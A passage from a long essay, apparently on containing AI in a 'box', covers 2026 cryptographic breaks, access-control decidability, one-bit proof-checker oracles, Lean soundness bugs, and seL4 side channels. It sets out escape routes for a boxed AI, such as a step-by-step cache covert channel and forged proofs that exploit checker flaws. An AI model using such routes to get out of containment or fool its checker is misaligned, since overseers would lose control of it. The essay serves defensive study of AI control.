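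They also suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the evidence, much as people tell cautious stories about what might go wrong. Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a related general theory called infra-Bayesianism, in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A hypothesis can describe the filter, for example, and leave the rest of the building unspecified. The agent plans for the worst distribution in the set, and the true world only has to fit one of the partial descriptions.

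This makes the coverage condition easier to meet, since nobody has to model the whole building. But if a hypothesis doesn't specify what is inside the wall, its worst case includes a live cable and many other disasters, so the agent may find no plan acceptable. To get it to act, the defenders have to add a claim about the wall, and that claim can be false.

### How SIKE and HAWK lost their margins

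Cryptographers publish their security margins in advance and invite others to attack their designs, so researchers can see how much each new attack reduces the margin.

SIKE was a candidate in a competition held by NIST, the US standards institute, for encryption that could resist quantum computers. In 2022, after it had reached the fourth round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the full scheme in an hour on a laptop. Its security was supposed to depend on the difficulty of finding a hidden path between certain elliptic curves. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that the attack instead exploited extra points that the two parties exchange to complete the calculation, and that the general path problem may still be hard. The designers had measured the difficulty of a problem that the attacker didn't need to solve. The attack left no security margin, and longer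 keys would not have restored it, because the attack's running time grows far too slowly with key length. No deployed standard used SIKE.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on it in July 2026. HAWK relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles had proved in 2025 that a suitable symmetry in the lattice would halve the size of the problem, but nobody knew of one in HAWK until Claude Mythos Preview found it. Discovering and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing.

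The smaller recommended version of HAWK fell from 150 bits of security to at most 108, and the larger from 288 to at most 182, by the measure of attack effort in HAWK's specification. Less conservative estimates put them near 81 and 147. Anthropic also recovered working keys for a deliberately weak practice version in a few hours. No deployed system used HAWK, which was still a candidate for a NIST standard. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post by cryptographer Matthew Green, says doubling the key sizes could fix the scheme in theory. But its designers could not have added a margin that large without losing the small keys and signatures that were the reason to choose HAWK.

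The attack on HAWK combined a new symmetry with a familiar kind of lattice calculation, and the computation it requires still grows exponentially. A security margin could therefore have protected HAWK, and the larger version would have remained infeasible to break. NIST had already asked for closer study of the assumption that failed. Experts had some idea of what they didn't know, unlike SIKE's designers.

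Two less famous schemes did worse. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that Claude models recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption design, after only two queries. Another model found a mistake in the published security proof of a scheme called KINDI and built a working attack. Neither scheme had become a deployed standard, and their margins had looked adequate partly because few people had tested them.

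### RSA: a cheaper attack and a way round

An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key, so people long judged RSA's strength by how much computation factoring takes.

The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, with help from AI coding agents. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* stresses that he used a known algorithm, adapted to graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $414,000. He cut the cost of the most expensive stage about tenfold, which amounts to roughly three bits of security. Later that month, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit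 number using Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, and said this didn't affect 2,048-bit keys.

These errors are a matter of degree, and current keys had plenty of margin. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit key at about 74 bits of security. A 2,048-bit key has about 112, so factoring it takes about 270 billion times as much work. A 1,024-bit key has about 80, so factoring it takes only 64 times as much work as the number Lu factored did. Its margin is almost gone, but standards have already retired keys of that length.

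In the same month, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria published an attack that avoids factoring. The attacker needs temporary access to a service that applies the private key to any number it receives. After a very large number of requests and a long calculation, the attacker can forge signatures without ever learning the key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the effect on each key length:

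| Key length | Bits of security against factoring | Bits against the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 80 | 65 |
| 2,048 | 112 | 90 |
| 3,072 | 128 | 105 |
| 4,096 | 144 | 119 |

The new attack on RSA does not require factoring, so anyone who had modelled the attacker as someone trying to factor the key was prepared for the wrong kind of attack. It reduced the security of the RSA keys considered by 15 to 25 bits, leaving even the longest below the 128 bits that American and European agencies require, according to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). The researchers carried out the attack on a 1,024-bit key with the equivalent of 1,380 years of work on one processor core, whereas factoring the key would take an estimated 500,000 to a million years.

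Most deployed systems remained secure, mainly because they don't give attackers the access they need. Ordinary RSA signatures add padding, extra data in a fixed format, so an outsider can't get the private key applied to a number of their choice. Privacy Pass, which lets people prove to websites that they are legitimate visitors without identifying themselves, is an exception. An attacker would need about 2⁴³ tokens from it, comparable to one day's traffic at the internet company Cloudflare, and most operators change their keys regularly.

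In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with human experts, showed that the padding was weaker than people thought. It gives no extra protection if the attacker controls about half or more of the data block being signed. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that their method improved on the best known attack against 1,024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600, or nearly 11 bits. They also reduced the work of factoring each further 1,024-bit key in a batch by a factor of about 30. Neither result threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more, so systems that had relied on padding to exclude this attack were still safe if their keys were long enough.

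### When the mathematical assumptions fail

Computer scientists also make general assumptions about which problems are hard. If someone refutes one, real margins may shrink a lot or hardly at all.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Computer scientists long conjectured that the time needed must grow essentially as n² for the first and n³ for the second. An algorithm could refute such a conjecture and still make almost no practical difference. For example, lowering the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 would save less than 2% of the work (about 0.02 bits) on a list of a billion numbers, even ignoring overhead.

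The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical conditions, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in 2026. If an attack's running time grows more slowly than exponentially with key length, each extra unit of length adds less protection than the one before. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* mentions that people have used the refutation to build slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices, the kind behind the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Slower growth alone doesn't determine how many bits of security a key of a given size loses. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of leading cryptographers, still recommended moving to these standards after the refutation, which suggests that the loss at real key sizes was small.

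On 30 November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems related to those standards. Breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM with it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and older attacks need far less computation, so the algorithm does not reduce the existing margin. But it makes one way of adding margin less effective. Enlarging each building block of the lattice would raise security against quantum computers much more slowly than designers had expected. ML-KEM's stronger versions instead use more blocks of the same size. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before.

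Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break a scheme built on it. The published results of 2026 support this, since none of them made it practical to break a deployed standard at its recommended key length. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger thezvi reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted an official US warning on 2 December to hurry the move to quantum-resistant encryption. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would stop using P-256, a common elliptic-curve scheme. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of P-256's security margin is left.

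### Adding a different kind of protection

The review group, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, recommends the highest security level each application can support. It also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, and systems whose parts people can replace quickly. An attacker has to break both schemes in a well-designed hybrid. Longer keys wouldn't have protected messages encrypted with SIKE, but adding a second scheme would have kept them secret.

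Defenders of a box that holds an AI can copy this by adding a barrier that works on a different principle, as Ord and colleagues' reasoning about independent arguments also suggests. Green warns that different principles are scarce even in cryptography, where people have found only a handful of hard problems suitable for public-key schemes. Replacing a broken part quickly is harder to copy. NIST could drop HAWK because capable attackers had tried to break it before anyone relied on it, but the first attacker capable of breaking the box may be the AI inside.

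## The case for restricting the attacker's actions until they can be counted

A safety margin makes each of the attacker's moves harder, but defenders can also remove moves until few enough remain to check every one. Moon and Varshney's theorem already relies on such a restriction, because it covers only actions of a declared type. A box can restrict the AI much further. In the smallest useful version, the AI can cause only two outputs, yes and no.

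A smaller set of moves takes less time to check. Restricting the moves can also turn a question that no algorithm can answer in general into one that a simple program answers quickly.

### When no algorithm can tell whether a right will leak

An operating system keeps track of who may do what to which file. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes this as a table with a row for each user and a column for each user or file. Each cell lists the rights, such as "own" or "read", that the row's user has over the column's user or file. The system also has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes users and files. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a particular right into a cell that didn't contain it before.

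Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof builds a computer out of permissions. It imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each square of tape the machine has visited becomes a user. Each user owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
2. The symbol on a square becomes a right that the user holds over itself. The user at the machine's current position also holds a right that stands for the machine's internal state.
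3. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command. Suppose a rule tells the machine, when it is in state q and reads X, to write Y, move left and enter state p. The command looks for a user with the rights q and X, replaces them with Y, and gives p to the user before it. If the machine runs off the end of the visited tape, a command creates a new user.

The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide that, so no algorithm can answer the safety question.

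The result depends on how much the commands can do. Without commands that create users or files, the table can't grow, so a program could in principle examine every table the system can reach. But the problem is still as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in a proof about these single-operation systems, which relied on the false assumption that rights could only accumulate.

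### Four rules and a search for a path

In 1977, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published a fast algorithm for a more restricted system called take-grant. The system represents users and files as points, with arrows showing who has which rights over what. A user with the "take" right over another user can copy any right that user holds. A user with the "grant" right over another user can pass any of their own rights to that user. The only other rules let users create new points and give up rights.

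Users can create as many points as they like, so a program can't examine every diagram the system might reach, but it doesn't need to. In the simplest version, where everyone is an active user and may cooperate, Ann can gain the right to read the payroll file if and only if a chain of take and grant arrows connects her to someone who already has that right. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter.

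Suppose Ann can take from Bob, Bob can grant to Carol, and Carol can read the payroll. Ann can get the right to read the payroll, even though Bob can only give rights to Carol and not get any from her. Bob creates a mailbox that he can take from, and grants Carol the right to put things in it. Carol puts her right to read the payroll in the mailbox, Bob takes it out, and Ann takes it from Bob. A program can find this connection by following the diagram's arrows outward from Ann. It needs to follow each arrow only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the diagram.

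*Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, contrasts take-grant, which can be checked in linear time, with the general case, which no algorithm can decide. But take-grant can't express many of the policies people want. Graham and Denning's scheme, in which owners control access to their files, can express more, and an algorithm can still check it in time proportional to the cube of its size.

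Harrison and colleagues compare their result to one about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, meaning that it allows two readings of the same text. But there is a test that only unambiguous grammars pass. It also rejects some unambiguous grammars, but this does little harm because most programming languages have a grammar that passes. Defenders likewise need only one box that passes a reliable test, not a method that judges every possible box.

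### What the proof against containment rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the theory of what computers can decide to AI itself. They suppose that somebody has written a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always determines correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people. They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any Turing machine T and input I and does two things:

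1. It runs T on I.
2. If that run ever finishes, it carries out an operation called HarmHumans.

HaltHarm does harm exactly when T finishes. Harm could therefore determine whether any Turing machine finishes on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s. So no procedure can do what Harm is supposed to do.

Alfonseca and colleagues correctly prove that no program can perfectly judge arbitrary programs. Their definition of containment requires such a judge, because the control strategy must block the AI whenever it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. A guard that blocks everything harmful and some harmless things as well fails this definition, although it would keep people just as safe. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, a small rate of error must remain, but their theorem allows all those errors to be unnecessary refusals, like the test's rejection of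 some unambiguous grammars.

The proof itself treats running T as harmless because a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. All the harm comes from HarmHumans, which the proof assumes the AI's language includes. If the defenders leave every such operation out of the action set, the AI can't run HaltHarm, and the proof no longer applies. The theorem doesn't address whether they have left out every one, which is the coverage condition and depends on the system's wiring and the people around it.

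*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, distinguishes, as Omohundro does, between particular programs, which people can often predict, and arbitrary ones. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. That helps when they understand the AI, but when they don't, it is safer to let it compute anything and restrict what the results can do.

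In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether an AI that is safe now will still be safe after it rewrites itself. He also argues that a second AI can't supervise the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor. But he accepts that people can certify narrow systems that have stopped changing. A proof checker is such a system, and it examines only the AI's output, not the AI itself, so it doesn't start this chain of supervisors.

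Alfonseca and colleagues know that programmers verify restricted programs. They dismiss the approach because they think an AI that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need rich information about the world and an unrestricted programming language. Their objection is about how useful a restricted AI would be, and Yudkowsky raised the same objection after granting almost everything else.

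### From a room on the Moon to one bit

Yudkowsky's dialogue on the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle begins when Alice suggests building an AI that only answers questions. Bob keeps finding something the AI could still exploit, and Alice keeps tightening the design:

| Alice's restriction | What Bob thinks could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | A mistake in its goals could make it want something else |
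| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | Currents in its transistors affect the radio waves that leave the chamber |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing of its hardware | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
| Nobody tells it about people | It can infer a great deal from its own code |
| Its answers are only a few bits long | It can choose when to answer |
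| Its answers come at fixed times | It can choose the answer that helps a hostile AI later |

The last objection concerns Alice's plan to ask the AI which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. The AI needs only one bit to answer, but it can give either answer, and nobody can tell whether the one it gives is honest.

Alice then proposes that the AI prove theorems chosen in advance, using only Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A checker reads each proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this complete system "might actually work", but immediately calls it useless.

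Bob stops looking for channels because the AI no longer controls what its answer means. The AI can make a sound checker output 1 only if the theorem has a proof, which it can then supply or withhold. So it has at most two options, and the defenders know that a 1 means the theorem has a proof.

### Extracting a design one verdict at a time

A related proposal keeps the checker's verdict as the only output but gets more information by asking many questions. Suppose engineers know that some circuit with a 1,000-bit description meets their formal specification, and they want to find one. They first ask whether any suitable description begins with 0. If the AI proves that one does, they ask about 00. If it proves that none does, the first bit must be 1, and they ask about 10. After 1,000 questions they have the complete description of the first suitable circuit in numerical order. The AI can't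 choose which circuit they get, because only one answer has a proof at each step.

The AI can easily prove a "yes" by showing the checker a suitable circuit, but a "no" covers every circuit that begins in a certain way, and an ordinary proof of it might be far too long. The proposal therefore uses interactive proofs, in which the checker questions the AI repeatedly and picks its challenges at random. An AI that defends a false claim will almost certainly fail one of them. In principle, such exchanges can settle every question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. These questions include Harrison and colleagues' safety question for systems that can't create new users or files. How much work the AI would have to do to take part is less clear.

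The AI could still refuse to prove something it knows how to prove. Its silence at the right moments might lead people to ask different questions and eventually build something dangerous. The defenders can reduce this risk by fixing in advance how each question depends on earlier verdicts. They can also wait the same time for every answer and treat a late one as silence. But they can't always tell a refusal from a problem that is too hard, and a fixed plan may leave out the questions they most need to ask.

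### A million transcripts

Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different transcripts. The defenders can decide beforehand what they would do after each one, and a program can go through the whole list. A thousand words chosen freely from a vocabulary of only 1,000 could form 10³⁰⁰⁰ texts, or nearly 10,000 bits. Real English is more predictable, but even at one bit per letter, a text of that length carries about 5,000 bits. That still allows too many messages for anyone to examine the consequences of each.

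A short list also limits how much the AI can gain by choosing well. Suppose the defenders replaced its answers with coin tosses, and the chance of disaster was then q. With N possible transcripts, q is the average risk over all of them, so the worst transcript can't carry a risk above

N · q

If q is one in a billion, 20 answers from the cleverest possible adversary have at most about a 0.1% chance of causing disaster. For the 1,000-word text, N · q is far above 1, so the formula puts no useful limit on the risk. The same is true when q is large. If one of Alice's two policies would be disastrous and the defenders will adopt whichever the AI names, even choosing by coin toss would carry a 50% risk.

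Verdicts from a sound checker leave the AI even less choice. Suppose each of the 20 questions has a provable answer, and the defenders stop permanently at the first silence. The AI then chooses only when to fall silent, if at all, so there are 21 possible transcripts. The drawback is that the defenders must also stop whenever a question is really too difficult for the AI.

These figures count only what the defenders read. While the computer searches for a proof, it also draws power, gives off heat and radio waves, and takes more or less time. None of these appears in the list of transcripts, and neither does the maintenance cable in the wall. Designers can count the outputs because they defined them, but nobody has a list of a machine's physical effects. Alice's thermite prevents anyone from examining or reconnecting the checker afterwards, but it can't undo what happened while the checker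 was running.

The link between the AI and the checker is also wide, since a proof can be millions of lines long and the AI chooses every line. Only the checker reduces the proof to one bit, so the count depends on the checker working properly.

### Is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis useful?

When Bob calls the box useless, Alice suggests asking it whether there is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Bob asks how that would save the world.

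AI has now done what Alice had in mind. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) lists this problem among hundreds of long-standing ones that people have solved with AI since September. OpenAI's models had already settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for moving fluids can break down, and proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

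None of these results came from a box like Alice's, which forbids rich outputs. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards certain approaches, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The work produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI released papers and computer code.

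A verdict-only box could have handled the final step. Lean's library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, so defenders could have submitted it and received a 1. It is less certain that Claude would have got that far without Alpöge's guidance. Anthropic explains that in an earlier attempt, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but discovered another result about the same function and offered to write it up as a paper. The box would have lost that result, because Alice's checker would have output only a 0.

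The single bit would still have been worth having, because many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis and a 1 turns them all into theorems. But it wouldn't satisfy mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true, and several are now trying to extract shorter explanations from the code.

Bob judges the box by a stricter standard, whether it would help the world survive other, unconfined AIs. He says that if Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, had owned such a box all along, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. Most of MIRI's work is thinking up theorems, and it rarely knows exactly which one it wants proved. Letting the AI suggest theorems would give it a rich channel again. The proofs of 2026 don't refute this, because mathematicians had stated those problems long before.

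The box could still be useful. Lean began as a tool for checking that software works as intended, and whether a program obeys a written policy is a yes-or-no question. A box that reliably answered it could help people strengthen the systems that another AI might attack, which is now ARIA's main aim. People could also use the method of extracting a circuit bit by bit to find programs that nobody had written. Neither use is possible when people can't state what they want as a theorem, as with the safety of a new molecule.

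### Checkers that accepted false proofs

A 1 also means only that the checker accepted a proof of the formal statement it was given. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed in October that the Lean proof OpenAI released for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), but anyone who took the checker's approval as a verdict on the paper would have been mistaken. Alice avoids this problem by fixing the theorem first, though she still has to rely on the checker.

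In 2026, people found several ways to make Lean accept false proofs. The first point release to fix one came out in July and repaired a flaw in the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks each step. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin discovered the flaw with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A Lean file can run programs while Lean processes it, and a malicious file could use the flaw to get any theorem accepted. Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, was not affected.

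Six days later the developers fixed a flaw that did get past comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check part of certain complicated definitions, which made it possible to prove "false", and therefore anything else. Nanoda, an outside checker written separately in another programming language, did check that part but had an unrelated bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. The disproof's author chose the expression that Lean never inspected so that the older nanoda would accept it.

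In August, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed six actual or possible soundness flaws that the developers had fixed, including these two. Two of the six could get a false proof past comparator. The security company Trail of Bits then found another route, outside the kernel. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that cuts pieces out of text and has two conflicting versions. By its logical definition the result is empty, but the compiled code returns the whole text. A proof that uses both can derive a contradiction, and from it Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. This works only if the proof relies on compiled code, which Lean lists among the proof's assumptions, so a careful user would notice it.

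A flaw of this kind lets the AI get a 1 for a false theorem, even though Alice's checker still outputs only a 0 or a 1. The AI then controls the answer, as Bob feared when Alice asked about the two policies. The effect is greater if engineers are extracting a circuit, because an AI that can get either answer accepted at every step chooses all 1,000 bits of the design itself. The engineers could check the finished circuit against their specification separately, but the AI could still choose any circuit that passes, including one with harmful features the specification doesn't mention. If a bug lets a proof take over the computer that runs the checker, even the one-bit limit may fail.

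A boxed AI would have good reason to look for such flaws, and GPT-5.6 had already helped people find two of them. These flaws allow moves that the defenders left out of their model, and they are in the part of the design that was supposed to keep the list of moves short.

The people who verified the Riemann proof guarded against this by running the checks on an exported copy that can't execute any code, according to their joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). They used several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version probably won't be present in another. The false Collatz proof shows that this offers less protection when somebody can write a proof to exploit a separate bug in each checker.

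Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, offer a stronger defence, because each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if set theory is sound. An AI would then gain nothing from studying the checker's logic, and would have to find a mistake in something the proof assumes is correct, such as the compiler or the chip.

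## Where do verified systems fail?

Every proof about a real system relies on parts that the proof doesn't cover. Even a proof checker that has itself been proved correct relies on a compiler and a chip. Optimists and sceptics therefore disagree first about how close to one a proof can bring c, the chance that the defenders' model covers everything the attacker can do. There is evidence on this question, because engineers have been verifying working systems for more than fifteen years and other people have tried hard to break some of them.

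### One kernel and its list of assumptions

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can damage everything else on the machine. seL4 is a kernel small enough to verify. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the original proof, which covers about 7,500 lines of C code. They wrote one specification of what the kernel should do in response to each request and a more detailed one of how it should do it. Two refinement proofs, the kind Moon and Varshney used, connect the first specification to the second and the second to the C code. The proofs assume nothing about what programs running on the kernel do with the memory they can reach, so the result holds for every program, including a malicious AI.

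The proof took about 20 person-years. The step from the detailed specification to the C code exposed 160 bugs, and testing, early use and automated analysis found only 16 of them.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, a few hundred lines of assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel were correct. The current list, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, no longer includes the compiler on some types of processor, because an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the C code. But the list has also gained assumptions, such as that devices able to write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved.

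One assumption applies only to a later theorem that secrets don't leak from one program to another. The assumption is that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can travel, and the developers add, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem doesn't cover timing, but it is still valid for the channels in the model, which include everything programs could store in the kernel's memory.

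For defenders who need secrecy on such a machine, c is therefore 0, and their safety depends on h, the chance that the model leaves out a usable exit, and f, the chance that the attacker finds it. But the proof that programs can't change data without permission doesn't need this assumption, so seL4 protects a box much better against an AI that tries to overwrite the guards' software than against one that tries to get a message out.

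### How a cache carries a message

A side channel is a physical or timing effect that carries information even though the system's design does not treat it as an output. Many side channels in ordinary processors involve caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data.

Suppose two programs take turns on one processor, and the kernel has given them no memory in common. The first, a Trojan, knows a secret and wants to pass it to the second, a spy. They can do this one bit at a time:

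1. The spy reads a block of its own data, which fills the cache.
2. The Trojan takes its turn. To send a 1, it reads a lot of its own data, which pushes the spy's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The spy reads its block again and times itself. A fast reading means that the data was still in the cache, so the bit is 0. A slow one means that the processor had to fetch the data from main memory, so the bit is 1.

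Neither program has accessed anything it shouldn't, so a proof about memory access can be correct and still fail to account for the message. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the standard interface between hardware and software has never specified how fast the hardware works, and lists several published attacks that exploit this. On ordinary processors, h is therefore close to 1 as well.

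### Bringing time into the model

Sison's group at the University of New South Wales is trying to close these channels with what it calls time protection. The kernel must either divide each part of the processor's hidden state among programs or reset that part before the next program runs.

A reset flushes the old contents and then waits, because the time a flush takes can also leak information. If a flush takes between 10 and 30 microseconds, depending on what the Trojan did, the kernel must always wake the spy 30 microseconds after the flush starts.

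Large caches are fairly easy to divide, because the kernel can choose memory addresses that put each program's data in a different region. The small caches inside each processor core can't be divided this way, so the kernel has to flush them. Qian Ge, who tested Intel-type and ARM processors for her 2019 thesis, found that they had no instruction for flushing many parts of the state inside each core, so the kernel could not close some timing channels.

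The group tried to get round this in software by loading the cache with harmless data. It couldn't verify that this worked without an exact model of how each cache decides what to discard, and manufacturers might not want to reveal that. So it worked with ETH Zürich on hardware that is easier to reason about. Their Cheshire platform has an instruction that flushes all the hidden state in a core and then waits until a set time. It also has a large shared cache with partitions of variable size, which the kernel can flush separately. This work applies Omohundro's method to a chip by rebuilding the system until the model covers what is left.

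By 2026, the group had written down the requirements formally and was still adding them to seL4's existing proofs. The completed theorem will apply only to hardware that meets the requirements. seL4's developers could then replace an assumption they know to be false with the narrower, testable assumption that the chip's instructions reset what they are supposed to. The new theorem will cover only timing leaks through the processor's hidden state, not signals sent through power consumption or radio waves.

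Sison also describes a gap between the kernel's abstract specification and the reference manual that programmers rely on. Nobody had proved that the specification behaves as the manual describes. One difficult case is a request that waits for a signal from another program, because any number of unrelated events can happen before the signal arrives. According to Sison, nobody had proved such a property for any kernel, although his group had almost finished some cases. Without such proofs, a verified program running on a verified kernel still depends on an unproved description of how the kernel behaves.

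### A weekend attack on a compression library

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a library for compressing files, in Lean, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who blogs as kirancodes, set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip and described the attempt in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't see that the code was verified and give up looking for bugs.

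Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed a target huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, they found two bugs outside the application code but no memory errors within it, although such errors have affected older compression libraries for decades.

The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. The largest number it can handle is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and if n has that value, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program copies a file into them as if there were room for all n. A 156-byte ZIP file that gives a false size can trigger this. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan wrote.

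The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers. A false size in a header makes the program try to allocate more memory than the computer has and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the code.

A weekend of fuzzing can't show that no bad input exists, and the clean result is partly due to Lean's type system, which prevents many memory errors in any Lean program. The theorem about compressing and decompressing covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, but an attacker would write a malicious file by hand. The runtime bug is the most worrying result for a box, because every Lean program's trusted base includes the runtime, along with the parts of Lean whose flaws let people get false proofs accepted.

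### Compilers and distributed systems

Gopinathan compares the result with an older one from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which writes random C programs that have only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, it was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and they got every compiler they tested to produce wrong code without any warning.

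The testing tool Csmith found errors in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, but they were in parts that the proof didn't cover. According to a study quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), CompCert had none of the bugs in the middle stages of compilation that Csmith had found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

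Csmith did find problems in later versions of CompCert. A CompCert developer, commenting on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, recalls that adding support for longer integers left some cases unhandled, and the compiler stopped with an internal error when it reached them. Because it stopped, it didn't produce a wrong program. Defenders would like a box to fail the same way, by refusing to act.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep several computers working together. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers. In the study's summary, which Jones (2017) posted to a system safety mailing list, they traced the bugs to violations of many different assumptions behind the proofs. Faria (2017) thought the summary alone might mislead people, and replied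 with more of the study. Fonseca and colleagues had searched specifically for errors in the verified protocols for more than eight months and found none. All the bugs were in the specifications, the tools, or the thin layer of code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network.

Failures in the specifications are the hardest to guard against. Engineers can address faulty connecting code by extending the proof to cover it, but a larger proof against the same wrong specification won't help.

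### The libcrux dispute

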